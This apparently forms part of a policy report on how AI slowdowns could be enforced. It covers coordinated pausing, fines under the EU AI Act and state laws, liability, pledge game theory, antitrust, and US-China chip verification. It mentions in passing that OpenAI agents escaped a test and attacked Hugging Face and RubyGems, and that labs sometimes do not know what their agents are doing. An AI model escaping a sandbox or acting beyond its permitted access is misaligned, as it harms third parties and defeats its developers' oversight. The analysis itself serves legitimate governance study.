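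### Getting rivals to stop together

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international pause, has published its own account of how pauses could fail. Besides an overhang, it worries that companies will move to countries without a pause, and that developers who ignore it will overtake those who comply. Its main answer is to make the pause international. A narrower scheme deals with rivalry between companies. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, researchers in AI governance, set it out in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

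1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses specified work.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the danger and develop safeguards.
5. Developers resume once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in what would make a developer stop.

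| Version | Why a developer would pause | A likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public presses it to | A company can ignore the pressure |
| Agreement | It has promised other developers | Competition law may forbid the deal |
| Shared auditor | It has agreed to act on the findings of one auditor that tests everyone's models | Everything depends on that auditor |
| Law | A statute requires it | Passing and enforcing the statute takes time |

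Competition law is a serious obstacle to the second version, because rivals who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel even if their motive is safety. The shared auditor may reduce that risk but not eliminate it, since developers don't have to deal with each other directly. Only the fourth version binds a company that refuses to join.

The pauses of 2026 went no further than the second step. OpenAI halted work on its own models, but no arrangement required other companies to follow. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that preceded OpenAI's broader pause. Nothing suggests that the release was a response, and Anthropic may have had good grounds to think its own model did not share the fault. A coordinated scheme would have required Anthropic to say so. It would also have needed a definition of "related work", since a fault in one company's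 network filter might not matter to other companies, but a model's new ability to evade such filters would concern everyone training agents.

Companies' existing commitments tend to work in the opposite direction. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, according to 80,000 Hours. Tech Trenches describes a June pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same, so any one rival could release Anthropic from the pledge by not slowing down. A pledge that took effect once three of the four largest developers had joined would be easier to trigger, but the fourth would then take customers from the others.

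Opponents of a slowdown mention China more than any other rival. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not draw on American progress. They draw on it by distilling American models, buying the same training data later at a lower price, and copying methods that others have shown to work. Chinese companies would therefore have less to copy if American companies slowed down. The article concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

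Holding new models back from public release would reduce the American lead by less, and might even extend it, because Chinese developers would have to wait for the models they learn from. But it would not slow American research, which is the purpose of a waiting period. A four-month delay like the one Gould and Bostock calculated would use up more than half of a seven-month lead if Chinese research continued at full speed. How much Chinese research slowed would depend partly on distillation, which American companies are trying to stop. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that holds, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but an American slowdown will also slow them less.

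## Penalties, liability and the gain from breaking the rule

A company that waits 60 days, admits an auditor or holds back a model loses money by doing so, and a rival that ignores the same rule may pick up its customers. Economists who study law enforcement usually start from the case of a firm that cares only about profit. Such a firm complies with a rule if

pF > G

A firm gains G by breaking the rule and has a chance p of being caught and punished with a penalty F, so the expected penalty is pF.

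### A model released six weeks early

A hypothetical developer has an annual turnover of $50 billion. The law allows a fine of 3 per cent of turnover, or $1.5 billion, and the developer's lawyers put the chance of punishment at 20 per cent, so the expected penalty is $300 million. The developer has a new model that will add 5 per cent to its turnover, or $2.5 billion a year. If it skips a required test and releases the model six weeks early, it gains 6/52 of that, or about $288 million. The expected penalty exceeds this gain by only about $12 million, so the developer obeys the rule, but small changes in the assumptions would reverse its choice.

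| Change to the example | Expected penalty | Gain | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $288 million | Obey |
| Chance of punishment is 19% | $285 million | $288 million | Violate |
| Release is seven weeks early | $300 million | $337 million | Violate |
| Fine comes three years later, with interest at 10% | $225 million | $288 million | Violate |
| Regulator imposes half the maximum | $150 million | $288 million | Violate |
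| Only 60% of the extra revenue is profit | $300 million | $173 million | Obey |

The last row corrects a bias in the example, since a firm should compare the fine with lost profit, not lost revenue. But six weeks of sales may understate the gain from breaking the rule, because early customers tend to stay, and a developer that uses the model for its own research gets a head start on the next one.

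Real managers also care about their reputations and whether they hurt people, and companies often obey rules they could profitably break. The condition is still useful to a legislator, because a rule that depends on managers' good character is least effective against the companies that most need restraint.

### Europe's fines so far

The EU's rule is close to the one in the example. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, which sets the AI Act's fines for developers of general-purpose models, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year, or €15 million if that is more. The Commission must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and give it a hearing. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Refusing to hand over information, or to let the Commission evaluate a model, carries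 the same maximum. Banned uses of AI carry a higher maximum of 7 per cent or €35 million. Since 2 December 2026, these have included systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Because the ceiling depends on the previous year's turnover, it lags behind the current turnover of a fast-growing company. If the developer in the example had doubled its turnover in a year, from $25 billion to $50 billion, a fine decided now could not exceed $750 million. With a 20 per cent chance of punishment, the expected penalty would be $150 million, about half the gain.

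The timetable weakened deterrence further. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to EUbusiness. SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says that developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale when the duties began. In July 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. That delay did not change the rules for general-purpose models, but a company could reasonably conclude from it that European deadlines are negotiable.

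The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information soon after gaining the power to do so, on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One, sent to developers, covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself, demand corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in the EU.

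The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks in October and again on 6 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information. It had announced no fines under the powers that had taken effect four months earlier.

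### What goes into a 20 per cent chance

A violation is punished only if several steps all succeed, so the chance of punishment is the product of their chances. Suppose the Commission has a 60 per cent chance of learning about a violation and, if each earlier step succeeds, a 60 per cent chance of establishing that the Act covers it, a 70 per cent chance of proving negligence and an 80 per cent chance of defending the fine in court. The chance of punishment is then about 20 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the European cases illustrate the first two steps.

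The Commission depends heavily on companies' own reports. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that OpenAI failed to submit a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A penalty for failing to report does little good if the company hasn't noticed the incident. It could even discourage companies from looking, unless the law also punishes inadequate monitoring.

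It is also unclear whether the Act applies to a model in testing. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt that the Act covers the summer's attacks, while a Commission official maintains that it can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties last from the start of a large pretraining run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, thinks the question is unresolved because the Act has its origins in product law.

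If the Commission won that argument conclusively, the chance of punishment in the example would rise from about 20 to 34 per cent. This would increase the expected penalty as much as raising the maximum fine from 3 to 5 per cent of turnover. A legislature that wants more deterrence can often get it more easily by clarifying a rule's scope or paying for inspectors than by raising a fine.

The power to restrict sales may worry companies more than any fine. If Europe supplied a quarter of the developer's $50 billion turnover, losing that market for three months would cost it about $3.1 billion in sales, twice the maximum fine. But officials are more reluctant to use sanctions that do more damage, particularly against American companies while President Trump accuses the EU of targeting them. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a developer could also respond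 to a restriction by saying it has fixed the fault or replaced the model.

### A million dollars in California

American state laws set far lower ceilings. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with an annual turnover of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Even if Illinois matched New York's higher figure and all three states imposed the maximum fine for the same conduct, the total would be $7 million.

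Small fines can be enough when compliance costs little. Most of SB 53's duties involve writing, publishing and reporting, so a large developer saves little by neglecting them, and a million-dollar fine with some bad publicity can outweigh the savings. The fine fails when an honest document would delay a release, because the developer then gains the $288 million in the example by violating the rule.

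In September 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including those for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court has tested the claim.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since used much broader law. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. The Associated Press'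 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

A claim on profits avoids SB 53's low cap on penalties, but having to surrender a gain deters a company only if punishment is nearly certain. If the company gains $288 million and has a 20 per cent chance of having to hand it over, the expected penalty is $58 million, so the violation is still profitable. To remove the incentive, a court would have to take five times the gain, which is the gain divided by the chance of punishment. Bonta may also find it hard to show which of OpenAI's profits came from careless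 testing. An order to change how the company tests its models could therefore be worth more to the public than the money.

### Making developers pay for harm

Legislators set fines in advance, whereas under liability a court makes a company pay for the harm it has caused. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm its models do would take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no official would have to judge the models first. This works only if victims can prove their cases and the developer can pay.

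It is hard to prove that a model caused harm when it only helped someone else do it. Suppose 100 criminals each try to break into a different hospital's computers. Without AI, 30 would succeed, and with a chatbot's help, 50 do. The chatbot caused 20 of the 50 break-ins, or 40 per cent, but nobody can tell which 20. In an ordinary civil case, each hospital has to show that its break-in would probably have failed without the chatbot. All 50 hospitals would therefore lose their cases, and the developer would pay nothing for the 20 break-ins its chatbot caused. If only 20 criminals would have succeeded without help, the share would be 60 per cent, and the developer might have to pay for all 50. A court could instead award each hospital damages in proportion to the probability that the chatbot caused its break-in. Some courts have done this in cases about drugs and asbestos, but it is an exception.

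The attack on Hugging Face was an easier case because OpenAI has acknowledged that its own agents carried it out. A developer might still answer that it never wanted the agents to escape. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Soares reports that Gori asked whether such a defence should succeed without an examination of what the developer did to prevent the escape. The directive, which covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume causation when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. But it compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face would have to rely on other law.

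The other limit on liability is the developer's wealth. Suppose a developer's new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss to society of $1 billion. A safeguard that costs $300 million would remove the risk and is clearly worth buying. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. On average, it would save money by leaving out the safeguard and going bankrupt if the harm occurred. Liability would also fail after a catastrophe that killed most people, because there would be no court to enforce it.

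The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed getting around this by having courts award punitive damages in small cases that reveal a risk of uninsurable harm, so that a developer pays for the catastrophe its conduct could have caused. But the US Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. For an incident that did $10 million of harm, they would normally be less than $100 million, which is small compared with the expected loss in the example. A legislature could authorise more, though the constitutional limit would still apply.

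Insurance could enforce safety privately, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its clients and charge careless ones more. To set a price, it needs a history of losses that are mostly independent of one another, but a fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of customers on the same day. In late 2025 W. R. Berkley, Great American and other insurers asked American state regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. The Financial Times reported around the same time that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, although another person familiar with the policy thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion threshold for harms in proposed federal legislation.

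The United States solved a similar problem for nuclear power by requiring each operator to buy about $500 million of private insurance for a site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to watch how the others behave. But the operators' liability stops at that total, so the scheme also protects the industry from the largest losses. A similar pool for AI would have few members, and a company about to win the market might not mind sharing its losses with the companies it was beating.

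### Two firms and a promise

Many AI commitments carry no penalty for breaking them. To see when such a promise should hold, suppose two developers each promise to delay new models until they have tested them. The table gives their payoffs on an arbitrary scale, with Firm A's first.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds back | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| Firm A races | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

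Suppose A and B have each promised not to race. If B keeps its promise, A gets 10 by racing and 8 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 4 each when they could have had 8. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper, argues that AI development has this structure and that the temptation to race grows with the number of competitors, because each one's restraint then achieves less.

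An expected penalty of 3 for racing would change the outcome. Against a firm that holds back, A would get 7 by racing and 8 by holding back. Against a firm that races, A would get 1 by racing and 2 by holding back. Any expected penalty above 2, the gain from breaking the promise, is enough to make both firms keep it, even if the penalty is smaller than the harm that racing does to the public.

Repeated dealings can sometimes replace the penalty. Suppose the firms play round after round, and a firm that races once can expect its rival to race for ever afterwards. It then gains 2 in the first round and loses 4 in every later one. Let d be the weight a firm gives to the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the promise pays if

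8 / (1 − d) ≥ 10 + 4d / (1 − d), which is the same as d ≥ 1/3.

The promise looks safe if firms care about next year at least a third as much as this year, as most companies do. If one firm thinks that racing now would win it a lasting lead worth 30 instead of 10, d has to be at least 0.85 for the promise to hold. The threat also works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Dasdan doubts that AI developers meet these conditions.

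The payoffs are open to dispute. If an undertested model could cause a disaster that also ruined its maker, racing against a cautious rival might be worth only 6. Each firm would then prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and an observer who can confirm that both are keeping their word may be enough, without any fine. Developers who say that they fear catastrophe but have to keep up with their competitors are in effect claiming to face these revised payoffs. If they are right, the embedded evaluators described earlier are more valuable than their lack of power suggests.

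### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was for a time the best-known promise of this kind. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk.

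Anthropic's reasons closely follow the payoff table. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on, and that promises by one company made little sense when AI was advancing so quickly. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also thought that the science of evaluation was less clear than it had hoped, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger line. Finally, it thought that some of the strongest security measures needed government help.

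These are serious reasons, but most of them were foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause regardless of what rivals did in the only circumstances where the pledge mattered. It could do so because it had written the policy itself and owed no customer, investor or official compensation for changing it. Anthropic would have bound itself more firmly by promising to pay a third party a large sum if it broke or weakened the pledge. It deserves credit for publishing the change, since a company could instead keep the wording and quietly interpret it so loosely that it no longer constrained anything.

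Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, frameworks and declarations from 0 to 3 on how they treat various risks, with 3 for specific provisions backed by enforcement. Only 2 per cent of the scores for broad risk categories were 3, and no voluntary framework scored 3 on any risk. On alignment and control, Anthropic's policy averaged 2.3 and the EU's AI Act 1.3, so the most specific commitments were in a document that Anthropic could rewrite. The scores are one person's judgments from April 2026, before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and they measure the wording of provisions, not their effects.

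### The accord and the record of earlier promises

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company is supposed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

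A company that ignored the accord could still be harmed. The federal government is a large customer, and its June order against Anthropic showed that it can shut off a product within hours. But nothing connects those powers to the accord's terms, so whether a company lost a contract might depend on its relations with the president rather than on whether it had neglected its auditor. The accord has had some visible effect. OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside evaluators as a way of meeting it, although the company had promised such evaluators two weeks before the signing.

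In 2023 a group of AI companies, which grew to 16, made eight commitments to the White House, including testing by outsiders and protection of model weights. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored nothing. Some of them may have had good security that they chose not to describe, so the study is better evidence about openness than about conduct. Without disclosure, though, outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept its promise and have little reason to rely on it.

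A promise to publish a document by a set date did somewhat better. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks for frontier models by February 2025. Of the 20 that eventually signed, 12 had published one by March 2025. The commitment didn't specify how strict a framework had to be, so a signatory could comply with a few vague pages.

After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry created a safety programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical firms in the early 1990s, when the programme had no outside checks or penalties, and found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. One explanation is that dirtier firms joined to improve their reputations. The programme did not expel them, so outsiders could infer little about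 a firm's conduct from its membership. An AI accord with no procedure for removing signatories could also attract companies seeking a better reputation.

### When restraint looks like a cartel

American antitrust law may forbid rivals to keep a joint promise even when they want to. It prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to delay new products resembles an agreement to limit supply. Private plaintiffs who prove a violation can recover three times their losses. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of a professional society that had banned engineers from competing on price because, it argued, cheap work would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe and held that only Congress could make that exception.

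A 2021 case against German carmakers shows why the rule exists. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler, at what were supposed to be technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI companies that met to agree on how long to test could likewise end up agreeing to keep testing to a minimum.

Much cooperation between AI developers is lawful. They can share information about a security flaw, help write a technical standard, or lobby together for a law that would bind them all. Each can also decide on its own to slow down. The legal risk is greatest when they promise each other to delay releases or limit training, because customers then lose products that competition would have brought them. Developers can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but a favourable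 letter doesn't prevent private lawsuits or bind foreign authorities. Signing an accord in the president's presence doesn't give them general immunity either.

Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption that covered, for instance, an agreement to wait 60 days after training, with a government observer at the meetings and no discussion of prices or customers. It could also require the wait by law, so that the companies wouldn't need an agreement. A penalty would then hold them to the wait instead of a promise, and antitrust law would still protect customers from any other agreements the companies might make.

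### Monitors in the smokestack

Penalties worked unusually well in the American acid rain programme, which Congress created in 1990. The programme turned "cut sulphur pollution", an idea as loose as "slow down AI", into an exact mechanism. Congress capped the total sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit, and the government issued tradable allowances, each good for one ton. At the end of each year, every plant had to surrender one allowance for each ton it had emitted.

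Most plants had to install continuous monitors in their smokestacks and report emissions for every hour. If a monitor failed, the plant had to fill the gap with an estimate, which rose with the length and frequency of failures, so owners had little to gain from a broken monitor. A plant that emitted more than its allowances covered owed a penalty of $2,000 per excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and had to make up the missing allowances from the following year's supply. The penalty was due automatically, so officials didn't have to prove intent or negligence or choose an amount.

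In the programme's early years an allowance usually cost between $100 and $200. A plant that emitted a ton without one saved perhaps $150 and risked a $2,000 penalty, so cheating would have been unprofitable even with an 8 per cent chance of punishment. With the monitors in place, the chance was close to 100 per cent. In 1995, the first year, every covered plant had enough allowances, and together they emitted about 39 per cent less than the law allowed. Emissions from power stations fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010, though later rules also contributed. Part of the early success was luck, because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper to ship. This helps explain why cuts cost less than expected, but it does not diminish the record of compliance.

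AI has no unit of harm comparable to a ton of sulphur dioxide. Monitors at power stations measured the pollutant itself, whereas a meter in a data centre measures computing, which is a poor guide to danger. One extra ton did a small amount of harm that a penalty could offset later, but releasing one dangerous model might do irreversible damage. Plant owners already had scrubbers and cleaner coal when the law passed, while nobody yet sells a proven method for making a highly capable model safe. Unlike power stations, AI developers could also move abroad or lose customers to Chinese competitors.

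Some AI rules come much closer to those conditions. A developer can log every use of a new model, so a legislature could set a fixed charge for each hour of forbidden research with the model during a waiting period. It could treat a missing hour of logs as an hour of violation, as the acid rain rules did with gaps in the data. It could also charge for each day that an incident report is late. In the example at the start, the developer gained $288 million over 42 days, or about $6.9 million a day. With reliable logs and an automatic charge, a penalty of $8 million a day would deter it. If the developer had only a 20 per cent chance of being punished, the charge would have to exceed $34 million a day.

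## Checking an agreement between rival states

Nobody can collect an automatic daily charge from the United States or China, as a government can from a company. If the two countries agreed to slow AI development, each would have to watch the other and decide for itself how to answer a violation. The idea of a slowdown appeals to people with different worries. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government in July for tools to slow AI if necessary. josefely (2026) wrote *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* for friends who want a slowdown because they fear for people's jobs, but don't realise how hard it would be to arrange.

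The proposal that "the US and China should agree to slow down" does not specify the limit, what each country must declare, who may inspect, what follows a suspected violation, or how a country can leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that specifies all five. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think AI may well cause human extinction. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, but one that only slowed development would need the same parts.

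| Part of the treaty | The draft's answer |
|---|---|
| Limit | No training run above 10^24 FLOP, and none above 10^22 without inspectors' approval |
| Declarations | A register of every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips within 120 days, updated at least every 90 days |
| Inspections | Continuous monitoring of declared clusters, and up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country |
| Response to suspicion | An explanation within five days, then sanctions, with force as a last resort |
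| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, during which the country gives up or disables its large clusters |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site where another country suspects a violation. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Verifying an AI treaty would mean counting chips as they leave the factory, finding the data centres that hold them, inspecting those buildings, and checking what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for these and related tasks on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, so they don't account for any secret progress by government laboratories.

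| Layer | Usable now | Needs engineering | Needs research, or speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Analysis of trade records | A chip registry; location checks by signal delay | Location hardware that resists tampering |
| Finding data centres | Rough detection from power use | Telling AI from other heavy computing | None listed |
| Inspecting them | Physical inspection | None listed | None listed |
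| Checking what chips do | Cloud companies' billing records; recognising training where the operator cooperates | Recognising training that the operator disguises | Meters on chips; proof of training; shared control of large runs |

Counting new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. Inspectors could therefore track each chip from a few factories to its first data centre. China's own chip industry would need the same monitoring. Taiwan, which Beijing claims, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but it is also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and already accepts nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement.

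The chips already in use are harder to count. Governments could trace many of them through several years of sales records, but each side would suspect the other of hiding some. The owner of a registered chip could prove roughly where it is, though the method can't find unregistered chips. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

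Larger data centres are harder for a country to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find one with 100,000 H100 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Electricity use explains much of the difference. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 100,000 chips draw about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Ten thousand chips draw 14 megawatts, which would not be unusual for a factory.

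Power readings can't show whether a building is training an AI model or simulating the weather. Ansari found no published study of how often these readings raise a false alarm. Inspectors therefore have to go inside, and on-site inspection is the most mature layer of verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspectors are expensive, though, and can't visit a building they don't know about.

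### Checking what the chips are doing

Even a complete list of data centres would not show whether anyone was breaking the limit, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Software can tell the two apart from patterns in power use and network traffic. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, it recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but the computers' operators were not trying to disguise what they were running.

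Inspectors could ask for proof of training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used between them. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the computation on a computer both sides trust, and check that the results match. If the developer had falsified 2 per cent of the intervals, checking 100 random intervals would catch at least one falsified interval about 87 per cent of the time. No one has yet built a secure version that works at the scale of a frontier model, and the method can't reveal training on computers that the developer never declared.

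A cruder solution is to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, training required far more traffic between chips than running a finished model did, so slow cables would let the chips run finished models but not train large ones efficiently. This advantage may not last. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Nobody knows whether frontier models could be trained this way.

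Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed. They would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to install the meters. Ansari estimates that more countries could have this ability by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view.

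In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) reports that a small group of engineers is working on technology for checking an agreement between rival states. Fist and colleagues want the American government to speed up such work because doing so would be cheap and would keep an agreement possible.

The hardware would not have to be unbreakable. A state with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but it would struggle to do so on thousands, one at a time, without leaving evidence. Ansari therefore recommends protection that reveals tampering, as the IAEA's seals do. A flaw that someone introduces during design or manufacture would be more dangerous, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

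### How long a violation would take

Since no layer is reliable alone, the treaty has to allow for some cheating and ask how far it could go before anyone noticed. Breakout time is how long a party that starts to violate a limit needs to reach the dangerous result. For a training run it is

T = F / (n × s)

where F is the computation the run requires, n is the number of hidden chips, and s is the useful work each chip does per second.

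Suppose the dangerous result takes 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. With 10,000 undeclared chips, the run takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days.

If inspectors visit every 90 days, they will come three times before the smaller cluster finishes its run, even if the run starts the day after a visit. The larger cluster could complete three such runs between two visits. A run can fit between visits only if the cluster has at least about 32,000 chips. But the larger cluster is much easier to see from outside, so watching for new power lines and cooling equipment would work better against it than visits on a fixed schedule. Those visits help against the smaller cluster only if the inspectors go to the right building.

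Inspectors also have to find the cluster early enough for governments to stop it. If they discover the 10,000 chips on day 90, governments have 199 days to argue, threaten and act. That is probably enough, but the margin shrinks as training methods improve. The next table assumes that each year the same result needs a third as much computation as the year before, in line with the Epoch AI estimate used earlier.

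| Hidden chips | Breakout time now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,894 days | 965 days | 322 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 96 days | 32 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |

Training would take almost eight years today on a cluster of 1,000 chips, which Scher and colleagues are not sure anyone could find. After two years of such improvement in training methods, it would take less than one. A treaty that counts only chips therefore weakens every year, unless it also restricts research into better training methods or keeps lowering the number of chips that anyone may hold without monitoring.

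### What the Iran deal did

The idea of designing an agreement around breakout time comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Before the deal, Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The deal lengthened that time to about a year by limiting Iran's centrifuges, enrichment level and uranium stockpile. Inspectors monitored the declared sites continuously. If Iran refused access to a suspected site, the dispute could last up to 24 days, a tolerable delay when breakout takes a year.

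Some supporters of an AI pause would copy this method. They would decide how much warning governments need, then cap AI capabilities far enough below the dangerous level to provide it. One such proposal asks for a breakout time of two to three years, because an estimated three years might turn out to be one. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by cutting the number of chips that anyone may hold, or even by ordering companies to delete their most capable models. Deletion couldn't bring capabilities below those of the best model whose weights are already public.

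Uranium enrichment and AI development are most alike in how progress accelerates. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade, so a country with such a stock is close to it. Likewise, a capable AI model can speed up work on its successor. But physicists can calculate how long a given number of centrifuges would take to reach weapons grade, whereas nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model requires, or how much an existing model would help. Iran also had no bomb, while the United States and China already have large stocks of chips and models. And models are files, so unlike uranium, they can be copied.

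The deal also required Iran to accept inspections from which the nuclear powers on the other side were largely exempt. China would surely reject such unequal terms, so a treaty between the US and China would have to allow foreign inspectors into both countries.

IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits before President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and in early 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated that it could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days. Inspection worked while both sides wanted the deal, but it could not make either side stay in it.

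### Limits on training and on thought

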